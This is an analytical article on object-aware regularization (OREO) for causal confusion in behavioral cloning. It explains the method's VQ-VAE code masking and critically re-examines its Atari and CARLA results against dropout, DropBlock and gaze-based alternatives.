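# Object-aware regularization (OREO) and causal confusion in imitation learning

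## What causal confusion is

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations, with no score to maximize. Causal confusion occurs when the agent predicts the expert's actions well by relying on something that accompanies those actions but doesn't cause them, and then fails when it has to act for itself. Object-aware regularization (OREO) is a training method meant to prevent this by randomly hiding objects in the image while the agent learns. Park, Seo and colleagues, at KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, presented it in 2021 in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

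### Copying and acting

Behavioral cloning (BC) is imitation learning in its plainest form. Each training example pairs an observation with the action the expert took, and a neural network learns to predict the second from the first, exactly as it would learn to label photographs. The resulting map from observations to actions is the policy, written π. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

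$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, s is what the policy observes, a is the expert's action and θ is the network's weights. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. The definition has changed little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the same formula but replaces s with the history of observations and a description of the task.

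This loss does not depend on what happens after the policy acts. That is fine for labeling photographs, since a wrong label does not change the next photograph, but a driving policy's steering affects what its camera records next. The policy is therefore trained on states from the expert's driving but used in states that result from its own. This mismatch is called distributional shift, or covariate shift when only the inputs change and the right action for each input stays the same.

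This mismatch can make errors compound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a known bound, under which a policy that errs with probability ε per step can accumulate total error that grows like T²ε over T steps, because one early mistake can spoil every step after it. With one error per thousand steps, a run of a thousand steps could then have a thousand bad steps rather than one. The DAgger algorithm reduces the growth to Tε by having the expert provide the correct actions for the states the learner actually reaches, so the expert must remain available during training.

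### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, argued that distributional shift often does its damage in a specific way. Their illustration has two cloned drivers. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard. Model B sees the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both reach low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings that rule is nearly always right. On the road the light stays off until A brakes, so A has no reason to start.

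A did worse than B despite having more information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion, or causal misidentification, which they define as the failure of a cloned policy that has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions.

Their causal graph shows where the misleading correlation comes from. The state at time t has components X₁ to Xₙ. Some of them, such as a pedestrian in the road, cause the expert's action A. The rest, such as the brake light, are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, together called Z, influence all the components. For example, the driver brakes for a pedestrian, which turns on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver brakes again, and the light and braking appear together in the data. Once the policy is driving, Z contains the policy's past actions instead of the expert's, so the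 light no longer reliably predicts the correct action, although the pedestrian still does.

Behavioral cloning estimates p(A | X), how often the expert braked when the light was on. The goal is to estimate p(A | do(X)), how often the expert would brake if someone intervened to switch the light on. If the road were empty, the expert would keep driving despite the light. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand, which cuts the arrows leading into it in the causal graph. de Haan and colleagues model any shift in the states as such an intervention, so a policy that gets p(A | do(X)) right is robust to the shift. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can get p(A | do(X)) right everywhere only if it has the correct graph.

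Recordings alone may not reveal that graph. In MountainCar, a simple task of driving a weak car up a hill, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the state and measured how much information each variable gave about the expert's next action. The previous action, a nuisance variable, gave 0.654 bits, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 for the two real causes. The standard method is to hold the past fixed and see which variables are still informative, but all three then dropped below 0.03 bits because the present state follows deterministically from the past.

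### Evidence that it happens

To test the idea with a known source of confusion, de Haan and colleagues built confounded Atari, a version of three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) with a small white number in the lower left corner of each frame representing the previous action. During training the number shows the expert's last action, and when the policy plays, it shows the policy's own. They compared this with original Atari, the same games without the number, using the same demonstrations and network architecture. In confounded Pong the policy reached a lower validation loss than in original Pong but earned less reward. Including the previous action also hurt performance in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Park and colleagues later extended the Atari setup to 27 games, giving the policy a single frame at a time.

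A planted number shows that the failure can happen, but not that it happens naturally. For a natural case, de Haan and colleagues cite results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out demonstrations (lower is better), but driving got worse. The distance covered was 144.92 with history and 268.95 without, and average collisions were 6.49 with history and 3.38 without, though with wide and overlapping spreads. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence. It is strong evidence that a policy can predict better and drive worse, but the comparison does not show which cue the policy with history was using.

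Wen, Lin and colleagues proposed an answer in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). When a car is waiting at a red light that turns green, the expert's actions run brake, brake, brake, then throttle, throttle, throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action matches this record at every step except the switch to throttle, but when it drives the car itself, it never leaves the junction. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and expect it wherever expert actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. In each of six simulated robot tasks, they found that the cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's was. Some of their simulated cheetahs never started to run. They also point out that de Haan's experiments are all copycat cases, since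 the planted variable is always the previous action.

Not all imitation policies have the copycat problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found it in older regression-based robot policies. Newer diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, depended on their past actions less than the experts did.

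### The Pong scoreboard

Park and colleagues supply a cleaner example, with nothing planted and no history in the input. Ordinary Pong shows the score at the top of the screen, and a player has no need of it to hit the ball. They trained one BC policy on normal frames and another on frames with the score masked out, then tested each both ways. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so results run from −21 to 21. These are averages over four runs:

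| Training frames | Tested with score visible | Tested with score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 ± 1.4 | −15.6 ± 9.2 |
| Score hidden | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.6 |

The −15.6 is somewhat ambiguous, because the first policy never saw a screen with the score blanked out during training, and some of the collapse may come from that unfamiliarity. The spread across runs is also large. The left-hand column is harder to explain away. Both policies play on the normal screen, which only the first saw in training, yet the second scores almost 13 points higher. Hiding the score during training produced a better player, as in the dashboard story.

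### Searching for the right mask

The direct remedy for a policy that uses the wrong variables is to find the right ones, which de Haan and colleagues do in stages.

1. For images, they first train a β-VAE, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and encourages each number to capture a separate factor. Pong gets 30 of them.
2. They then train one policy under random masks. A mask G is a string of n zeros and ones, one per feature, and amounts to a guess about which features are causes. At each training step they draw a mask at random, zero out the features it excludes, and feed the network both the surviving features and the mask. With 30 features there are about a billion masks, and the one network learns a policy for all of them.
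3. Last, they search for the correct mask. In one mode they collect states, pick those where the differently masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favor masks whose policies agree with the answers. In the other they play whole episodes under different masks and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature helps, which steers the choice of the next mask.

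Searching by running the policy found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In confounded Pong and UpNDown, it reached the reward of a comparable policy trained without the printed number. Querying the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but was ineffective on Atari.

The method requires either an expert who is available to answer queries or tests in the environment of policies that may be based on wrong guesses about the causes. Neither is attractive for a real car. The method also needs features that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar state so that each number mixed the two, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

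Park and colleagues say they wanted a different method because interaction is resource-intensive. OREO keeps de Haan and colleagues' random masking but drops the search, and it masks whole objects rather than single features. There was some reason to doubt this would work, because de Haan and colleagues had tried masking without the search as a baseline, and it helped in only one of their three Atari games, UpNDown.

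### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer and colleagues think de Haan and colleagues found a real failure but misdiagnosed it.

1. A state and an action are confounded only if p(a | do(s)) differs from p(a | s).
2. The supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and both are on record. In the experiments the previous action is even part of the policy's input. Spencer and colleagues looked for a true confounder in these set-ups and did not find one.
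3. When every variable is observed, cloning converges on the expert's policy, given unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every state, and a class of policies rich enough to contain the expert.
4. So if cloning fails here, one of those conditions has failed. The remaining error then gathers on features that predict the action well and that the policy's own actions feed back into. Brake once by mistake, and the previous action is now "brake", which is a reason to brake again. That is covariate shift driven by feedback.

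I think they are right about the graph. In de Haan's graph, the past affects the expert's action only through the present state, so once the whole state is given, the two probabilities agree wherever the demonstrations have data. The driving recordings even contain the frames needed to distinguish the light from the pedestrian, but only the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it do this, and they are rare.

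How much this helps in practice depends on the conditions in the third premise. Spencer and colleagues repeated de Haan's experiments with stronger optimization and different model classes, and report reasonable results. In their main table, cloning scores 3258 on Hopper and the expert scores 3554, but the table covers low-dimensional control tasks and doesn't include Atari screens.

Later robotics work suggests that coverage is the condition that fails. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy enter a password on a keypad, which requires remembering how many buttons it has pressed, and added a training objective that forced the network to encode that count. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026; a different Park,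 but the same Levine as in the 2019 paper) generated an endless stream of simulated demonstrations, and adding history still lowered the loss and hurt performance. This rules out a shortage of data but not poor coverage, since unlimited demonstrations can still cover a narrow range of situations. Park and Levine name causal confusion and plain distribution shift as the two candidate explanations and don't choose between them.

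Spencer and colleagues concede that if something the policy cannot observe influences both its inputs and the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues are right and cloning fails even with infinite data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a simulated ant robot crossing a maze in wind that its sensors don't detect and the recordings don't include. The expert has access to the direction the ant is facing, but the clone has only a compass that the wind disturbs, so it learns turns that go wrong when the wind changes. Correcting for covariate shift does not help, because it changes how much each state counts in the loss but not the misleading relation between observation and action in the recordings. Tagor and colleagues propose dropping the compass from the input, but identifying it as the input to drop requires a causal diagram of the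 environment.

The dispute matters for OREO because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not identify what causes what. On Spencer's reading, this limitation matters little because there is no hidden cause to find. Anything that stops the policy from relying on one fragile feature may help, although broader demonstrations should help too and might reduce OREO's advantage. OREO is less promising if there is a hidden confounder, because hiding features at random gives the policy no way to tell the compass from a joint angle, and spreading its attention evenly would still include the compass.

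Confounded Atari resembles the first situation because the misleading number is visible, but Park and colleagues' version does not fit it exactly. Their expert is a DQN agent, a standard game-playing design that normally sees four consecutive frames, while their clone sees only one. The expert can see which way the ball is moving and the clone cannot, so the expert's previous action, which the clone can learn simply to repeat, may also carry real information about the ball.

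## How OREO hides objects during training

OREO adds two stages to behavioral cloning. First, a separate network learns to sort patches of the screen by appearance, using only the demonstration frames. Then, while the policy learns to copy the expert, OREO randomly chooses some kinds of patch and blanks out every patch of those kinds. It uses no information about which objects matter, so it hides true causes as often as nuisances.

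### Learning the codes

The sorting network is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a design that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). It compresses an image and then tries to redraw it. An encoder g turns the frame s into a grid of L cells, each holding a vector hᵢ. The model swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a learned list of K vectors, e₁ to e_K. The list is the codebook, and each entry is a code. Cell i gets code number

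$$q(i) = \arg\min_{k} \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

A decoder d then reconstructs the frame from the codes alone. In the Atari experiments, the frames are 84 × 84 grayscale images and the codebook has 512 entries. Three encoder layers each halve the width and height, leaving a grid of about 10 × 10 cells. With only 512 codes to describe every frame in the data, the model does best by giving similar-looking patches the same code.

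If z is the grid of chosen codes, training minimizes

$$\|s - d(z)\|_2^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[h] - z\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\mathrm{sg}[z] - h\|_2^2$$

The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", treats whatever is inside it as a constant, so each term adjusts only part of the model.

- The reconstruction loss, ‖s − d(z)‖², penalizes differences between the frame and its redrawing. It trains the encoder and the decoder.
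- The codebook loss, ‖sg[h] − z‖², pulls each code toward the encoder outputs that use it.
- The commitment loss, β‖sg[z] − h‖², pulls the encoder outputs toward their codes, so that cells don't keep switching from one code to another. Park and colleagues set β to 0.25, as in the original work, where van den Oord and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it. The training algorithm therefore copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output.

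The expert's actions play no part in this stage, so the codes reflect how things look and nothing about what they are for.

### Drawing the mask

The second stage is behavioral cloning with a mask.

1. Run every demonstration frame through the trained VQ-VAE and store the code of each cell.
2. Copy the weights of g into a new encoder f for the policy. From here on f keeps learning, while g and the stored codes stay fixed.
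3. For each frame, draw one random bit per code. The bit m_k is 0 (drop) with probability p and 1 (keep) otherwise. The default p is 0.5.
4. Give every cell the bit that belongs to its code. This is the mask:

$$M = (m_{q(1)}, m_{q(2)}, \dots, m_{q(L)})$$

5. Multiply the feature map f(s) by the mask, using the same bit for all channels of a cell, and divide by 1 − p. At p = 0.5 this doubles the surviving features, so that on average the policy's input has the same scale as it will have with nothing hidden.
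6. Update f and the policy π to minimize the usual cloning loss on the masked features:

$$L_{\mathrm{OREO}} = -\log \pi\!\left(a \,\middle|\, \frac{f(s)\odot M}{1-p}\right)$$

Park and colleagues draw five masks for each image and combine the losses, which they found helped slightly. After training, the policy plays without masks and no longer needs the VQ-VAE.

OREO therefore adds time to training. Training on about 50,000 frames took 6 hours, compared with 3 for BC, because OREO adds a VQ-VAE. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) left OREO out of its driving comparison because OREO trained too slowly.

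### Why it helps to hide whole codes

Dropout, the standard technique that OREO modifies, zeroes individual units of a feature map at random. Suppose the printed number in confounded Atari fills four cells, and all four have the same code. OREO hides the number whenever the random bit for that code is 0, which has probability 0.5. Dropout applied to each cell separately hides the number only if it zeroes all four cells, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Otherwise at least one cell remains, and the policy can keep relying on the number if one cell is enough to read it.

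This comparison makes dropout look better at hiding objects than it is. The PyTorch function in Park and colleagues' dropout baseline draws a separate bit for every channel of every cell, so it almost never blanks even one whole cell.

OREO's advantage depends on the VQ-VAE giving the number a single code. If the number is spread over m codes, the probability of hiding all of it falls to 0.5ᵐ. If it covers four cells and each has a different code, OREO is no more likely to hide the whole number than cell-by-cell dropout is.

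OREO is as likely to hide the ball as the number. If each has its own code, a quarter of the masks hide only the number, so the policy has to use the ball. Another quarter hide only the ball, and training on those frames reinforces the policy's use of the number. The remaining half hide both or neither. OREO therefore trains the policy to act when the number is missing, but doesn't train it to ignore the number when it is visible.

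Hiding objects is meant to address a failure of plain BC. In their slides, Park and colleagues say that a BC policy often focuses on a small region, usually the most noticeable effect of the expert's actions. With random hiding, the policy can't always rely on that region, so it also has to learn from the rest of the screen. But the number is visible again when the policy plays, and the method doesn't prevent the policy from giving it some weight.

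### What counts as an object

"Object-aware" is a loose description. A code stands for a visual type, and there is no rule that one type must match one object.

Several objects can share one code. Park and colleagues point out that both paddles in Pong get the same or similar codes. If the codes are the same, OREO cannot hide the opponent's paddle without also hiding the player's. The same problem could arise when a nuisance and a true cause look alike.

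One object can also take several codes. Each code gets its own random bit, even when the codes are similar, so the difference between "same" and "similar" codes matters. The evidence for object-like codes is a set of pictures of the code grid, colored so that similar codes have similar colors. In these pictures, a paddle split between two similar codes looks much like a paddle with a single code, but OREO would hide the whole split paddle only half as often.

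Even complete masking may reveal an object's position. Masking sets the object's part of the feature map to zero, and if the background's code is kept, the zeros show roughly where the object is. This reveals more about a moving paddle than about a number that is always in the same corner.

Neighboring cells may also carry information about the hidden object. This is an inference from the encoder's architecture, and Park and colleagues don't test it. The mask acts on the encoder's output, by which point each cell has already combined information from a wide window of pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of this window for layers with kernel sizes k and strides s:

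$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

Park and colleagues describe an encoder with three layers that have 4 × 4 kernels and stride 2, then a 3 × 3 layer with stride 1, then two residual blocks that each contain another 3 × 3 layer. Each cell of the encoder's output can draw on a window up to 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 70 pixels wide and equally high in an 84 × 84 frame, although the pixels near the middle of the window usually affect it most.

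So when the mask covers the printed number's own cells, many other cells could still contain some trace of it. Training might even encourage this, because f keeps learning and could lower the loss on frames where the mask hides the original by copying the number into neighboring cells with different codes. One could check directly by training a small classifier to read the number from the masked features.

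### Other ways to hide things

Several other methods also hide parts of the input at random. They differ mainly in what disappears together.

| Method | What disappears together | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | A single unit of the feature map | p = 0.5 |
| DropBlock | A block of adjacent cells | 3 × 3 blocks, p rising from 0 to 0.3 |
| Cutout | A square patch of the image | Sides of 10 to 30 pixels |
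| DROPOUT baseline (2019) | A single β-VAE feature | Each feature dropped half the time |
| OREO | Every cell with a given code | p = 0.5 |

DropBlock can remove a compact object all at once, but it cannot link two similar objects on opposite sides of the screen. Cutout masks the image itself, so when a patch covers the number, the encoder cannot pass information about it to neighboring cells. But even Cutout's largest patch covers only about 13% of the frame, so it usually misses any particular small object.

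The DROPOUT baseline, which de Haan and colleagues tried, masks features during training but leaves out their search. Like OREO, it is tested with every feature switched on. UpNDown was the only Atari game where it helped. It also improved results in MountainCar and Hopper, though less than the search did.

OREO may do better than the DROPOUT baseline, which uses the same basic idea, for several reasons. DROPOUT masks β-VAE features individually, so a nuisance spread over several features usually remains partly visible. Its policy also works on fixed β-VAE features, while OREO's encoder keeps learning. Finally, DROPOUT's network takes the mask as input, and the mask used in testing, which keeps every feature, is one of about a billion possible masks, so it almost certainly never came up in training. Neither team tested these differences separately.

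### Testing the design

Park and colleagues ran most of their design tests on eight confounded Atari games. They report human-normalized scores (HNS), where random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%.

The results improved as the drop probability p rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, so the default of 0.5 was not the best choice. A higher p also offsets some of the splitting described above, since a nuisance with two codes is hidden completely 56% of the time at p = 0.75, compared with 25% at p = 0.5. But choosing p well would probably require running the policy in the game, because in confounded Pong accuracy on held-out demonstrations was again not a reliable guide to the score.

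They tried codebooks with 64, 128 and 512 codes and found that too few or too many could hurt performance. This fits the idea that a small codebook groups nuisances with causes and a large one splits objects up, though they did not test that explanation. They took the defaults for both settings from earlier work and used them in every game.

The amount of data matters because the VQ-VAE has to learn from the same demonstrations as the policy. With 5 to 50 demonstrations per game, OREO always beat BC. It also beat Dropout and DropBlock except at 5 demonstrations, where Park and colleagues suggest that VQ-VAE training could be unstable.

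The researchers also gave the policy four consecutive frames, applying each code's mask bit to all four so that an object could not vanish from one frame and remain in the next. OREO reached a mean human-normalized score of 87.4%, compared with 62.3% for behavioral cloning. Both methods scored higher on the same games with a single frame, at 100.1% and 70.8%, so OREO did not prevent the added history from hurting performance.

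A comparison with DropBottleneck tests whether a method can learn what to drop. DropBottleneck discards features that are redundant for predicting a target, and Park and colleagues used the expert's action as that target. They argue that this should not fix causal confusion, because the nuisance helps predict the action and so isn't redundant. Results in four confounded games mostly support this. In Pong, DropBottleneck scored 8.2, better than BC's 3.2 but well short of OREO's 14.2. In CrazyClimber, it scored 60,997 to OREO's 55,523, but both scores varied by nearly 8,000 between runs.

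The remaining test asks whether the VQ-VAE's features are enough by themselves. Park and colleagues froze the VQ-VAE encoder and trained policies on its output:

| Method | Mean HNS | Median HNS |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Fixed VQ-VAE features + BC | 41.3% | 47.9% |
| Fixed VQ-VAE features + Dropout | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Fixed VQ-VAE features + DropBlock | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| OREO | 100.1% | 72.9% |

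Policies using fixed VQ-VAE features performed worse than those using no VQ-VAE at all. Park and colleagues argue that this is because features learned for reconstructing a frame lack the fine detail needed to choose actions. They had a similar problem when they reimplemented de Haan and colleagues' method. A policy using fixed β-VAE features predicted actions no better than chance until they also trained the β-VAE to predict actions.

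This rules out the idea that OREO works simply because VQ-VAE features are good. It doesn't show how much OREO gains from starting with VQ-VAE weights and training them further. The commands in the published code, *OREO* (2021), load those weights for OREO but not for BC, Dropout, DropBlock or Cutout. The encoder starts from VQ-VAE weights at every p, so the improvement with higher p suggests that masking itself helps. But there is no comparison in which masking by code and ordinary dropout both start from the same VQ-VAE weights and keep training the encoder. Without it, the results don't show that masking by code is better than ordinary dropout.

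## What the experiments show about reliance on misleading cues

Park and colleagues ran their main test on 27 confounded Atari games. They took demonstrations from the last 20 or 50 episodes of each game in the DQN Replay dataset, which records the games a DQN agent played while learning. They trained every method eight times per game and tested each policy over 100 episodes. OREO scored best in 15 games and beat behavioral cloning (BC) in 25, all but Asterix and Breakout.

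So OREO's policies play better. It doesn't follow that they rely less on the printed number, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Scores in confounded Atari

| Method | Mean HNS | Median HNS | Mean HNS without Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 73.2% | 44.1% | 58.9% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 65.8% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% | 53.5% |
| RandomShift | 88.1% | 47.6% | 56.5% |
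| de Haan and colleagues' method, no search | 71.7% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 76.4% |

RandomShift moves the image by up to four pixels and hides nothing. The last column is calculated from the published tables using the random and human scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reproduce the published averages.

OREO leads BC by 32.4 points on the mean but only 7.1 on the median, and most of the difference is due to how the normalized score treats Boxing:

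$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the reference human scores 4.3, so each extra game point adds about 24 percentage points to the normalized score. BC's 18.8 becomes 445% and OREO's 36.4 becomes 864%. Averaged over 27 games, this difference accounts for 15.5 of the 32.4 points between the two methods' mean scores. The median is the score of the middle game, which is Hero for BC and Q*bert for OREO, so it is not affected by how far ahead the best games are.

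The choice of human reference score also matters. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a later game-playing agent, lists a human Boxing score of 12.1. With that reference, Boxing would contribute only 5.4 points.

OREO still ranks first without Boxing, with DropBlock second. RandomShift doesn't hold up as well, falling from third place to below BC.

### Other comparisons

Park and colleagues also compared OREO with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy by practicing in the game. They tested two such methods on six confounded games:

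- GAIL trains a second network to tell the expert's states from the policy's, and rewards the policy for fooling it. It scored close to zero in most games.
- DRIL trains several cloned policies and penalizes the new policy for going where they disagree.

Both methods were given 20 million steps of practice, but OREO beat them in most games without any. The researchers acknowledge that more practice might reverse this result. They also used OREO to train the cloned policies inside DRIL, and DRIL then learned faster in CrazyClimber and Pong.

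De Haan and colleagues' method improved slightly when it could search for the right mask over 100 episodes, but it still did worse than OREO in most of the six games tested. Park and colleagues reimplemented the method themselves because the public code covered only MountainCar. CRLR, a causal-inference method that reweights the demonstrations, did worse than random play, with a mean score of −45.9%.

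The last comparison was in CARLA, a driving simulator. Park and colleagues trained on 150 daytime demonstrations and tested on 25 routes per task. These are success rates over four runs:

| Task | BC | Dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

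OREO improves greatly on behavioral cloning (BC), but ordinary dropout achieves more than half of that improvement on every task. On Navigation, OREO and dropout differ by about 5 points, and each has a spread of about 10 points across runs.

This test had no planted misleading cue, so it measures driving success and gives little evidence about reliance. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) later planted a cue in CARLA tests by drawing icons along the top of each frame to show the previous action, including a red circle for braking and arrows for steering. Their method uses a vision-language model to pick out the relevant objects and penalizes the policy's network for responding to anything else. Its driving score on familiar routes still fell from 62.4% to 44.7% when they added the icons. They compared it with BC and with methods that use human gaze, but not with OREO.

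### How much damage the number does

If OREO works by breaking the policy's reliance on the printed number, it should help less in original Atari, where there is no number. It helps just as much:

| | Original Atari | Confounded Atari | Cost of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 82.0% | 73.2% | 8.8 points |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% | 9.3 points |
| OREO's lead | 32.9 points | 32.4 points | |

Leaving out Boxing doesn't change the conclusion, since the number then lowers BC's score by 6.4 points and OREO's by 6.5. OREO keeps a slightly larger share of its original score, 92% compared with 89% for BC, but that is a small difference to base a claim on.

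The number also lowers BC's scores surprisingly little. In 8 of the 27 games, BC scored higher with the number than without it. A method that only stopped BC from using the number should return its score to about 82.0%, a gain of 8.8 points. OREO gains 32.4 points, so more than 23 of them probably come from something else.

Park and colleagues attribute OREO's gains on the original games to its protection against misleading cues that those games already contain. Their strongest example is Pong, because the scoreboard test had already shown that BC plays worse when it can see the score during training. On original Pong, OREO scores 12.5 and BC scores 3.7.

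But ordinary dropout reaches 10.0 on the same game, and DropBlock 11.6. Dropout almost never hides the whole scoreboard, yet it achieves 6.3 points of OREO's 8.8-point improvement. Making every feature a little unreliable may be enough to weaken the policy's dependence on the score, or the scoreboard may have little to do with the improvement.

The other explanation is that OREO acts as a general regularizer, making it harder for the network to memorize accidental details of a small dataset, whether or not those details are causally misleading. Such memorization could easily have happened in these experiments, because most games had between 24,000 and 85,000 frames, and Park and colleagues trained each policy for 1,000 passes through the data without stopping early.

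General regularization can't fully explain OREO's lead, because regularization doesn't always help. Cutout scores below BC on average, and so does RandomShift once Boxing is left out. Still, general regularization explains why OREO's lead is the same with and without the planted number. The natural-cue explanation does so only if the original games' own cues do far more damage than the planted one. That could be true, but Pong is the only game where Park and colleagues removed a natural cue to check.

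If Spencer and colleagues are right that causal confusion is a form of covariate shift, the two explanations are hard to separate. But they predict different behavior from a trained policy when someone changes only the cue on the screen.

### What the attention maps show

Park and colleagues also present attention maps from Enduro, a racing game, as evidence about reliance. To make each map, they average the absolute values of the encoder's final feature map over its channels, apply a softmax so that the strongest locations stand out, and overlay the result on the frame. BC's map is concentrated on a small area around the player's car and on the scoreboard. OREO's also covers the approaching cars, which a driver needs to see.

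This pattern fits the Enduro scores, where OREO more than doubles BC's result with or without the number. The training should also produce this pattern, since randomly hiding objects gives the encoder a reason to respond to everything on the screen, including misleading cues. The maps are evidence that OREO's policy has picked up something BC's missed, but not that it has stopped using the number.

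Such a map also shows only where the encoder's activity is strong. The later layers, which choose the action, can make no use of a bright region or depend heavily on a dim one. The maps cover a few frames of one game, where OREO had its second-largest gain, after Boxing.

### A second test, with human players

Banayeeanzade and colleagues re-ran OREO on 15 Atari games while testing their own method, GABRIL, which uses records of where human players looked. They turn the gaze from nearby frames into a blurred map g for each frame, and train the policy with the loss

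$$L = L_{\mathrm{BC}} + \lambda\,\|\phi(\psi(o)) - g\|^2$$

Here ψ(o) is the encoder's output for frame o, and φ turns it into the same kind of attention map that Park and colleagues drew for Enduro. GABRIL therefore trains the encoder to respond to the parts of the frame where the player was looking, and the player had no reason to look at a printed number.

| Method | Mean gain over BC, normal games | Mean gain over BC, confounded games | Share of normal score kept |
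|---|---|---|---|
| BC | | | 70% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |

The last column is a calculation from the published scores: each game's confounded score divided by its normal score, averaged over the 15 games.

OREO and GABRIL are tied on normal games. On confounded games, which add the number, GABRIL's lead over BC doubles and OREO's shrinks slightly. This would be expected if gaze made the policy rely less on the number and OREO improved it in some more general way. The results of combining the two methods also fit this explanation. Adding OREO to GABRIL raises the score by 8.9 points on normal games but only 2.2 on confounded ones, where a method aimed at misleading cues should help most.

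These averages cover 15 games with very uneven results. DemonAttack raises OREO's average considerably, because OREO beats BC there by 87% with the number present. Without that game, OREO's mean gain on confounded games drops to 5.9%, while GABRIL's is still 24.3%. OREO did worse than BC in four of the 15 confounded games: Alien, Assault, Breakout and Seaquest.

OREO's advantage was also smaller than in the original study. On the 14 confounded games that both teams used, its mean gain over BC works out at 21.8% in Park and colleagues' results and 10.5% in the re-test. Enduro changed most, from a gain of 117% to one of 6%. The two studies differ in several ways:

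- **Demonstrations.** Park and colleagues used a DQN agent's games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people, and threw out episodes in which the player was distracted or played badly.
- **Tuning.** Park and colleagues used default settings for OREO in every game. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for good settings for all their methods, including the learning rate and the number of frames the policy sees, which may have made BC harder to beat.
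- **Damage from the number.** On the shared games BC kept about 92% of its normal score in the first study and 71% in the second, so the planted cue was much more harmful in the re-test.

Neither study isolates these differences, so it isn't clear which of them reduced OREO's advantage. The third difference fits poorly with the claim that OREO works by reducing reliance on the number, because OREO had more damage to repair in the re-test but gained less.

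### Measuring reliance directly

Comparing original with confounded games can't show what one policy would do if the number on its screen changed, because the policies for each version were trained separately. Park and colleagues tested the policies trained on confounded games only on confounded screens, where the number always showed the policy's own last action. They hid the scoreboard in Pong for BC but not for OREO, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues report no such test for OREO either.

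It would be easy to test this by taking a trained OREO policy, freezing the number or replacing it with a random one, and seeing how the actions and the score change. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a similar test on a drone policy trained by behavioral cloning. On recorded flights, the policy matched the expert's choice of maneuver in 98.0% of frames, but it completed none of its missions. The researchers then swapped one input at a time for the same input from another frame. Swapping the previous command changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s, so the policy barely used the image or the goal.

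In a drone experiment, a policy trained without the previous command copied the drone's measured velocity instead. A policy trained with OREO could similarly rely on another cue to its last action. In Atari, that cue might be a visible effect of the action, such as the direction a character is facing. A test that changed only the printed number for the previous action would not detect this.

A policy could also pass a test like this by ignoring the screen altogether. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, deal with that by making two kinds of edit to the input of a robot policy. One kind should leave the action alone, such as adding an object away from the arm's path. The other should change the action by a known amount, such as moving the target. If R is how much the policy reacts to the first kind and S is how much of the required change it makes for the second, both between 0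 and 1, the score is

$$GF = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

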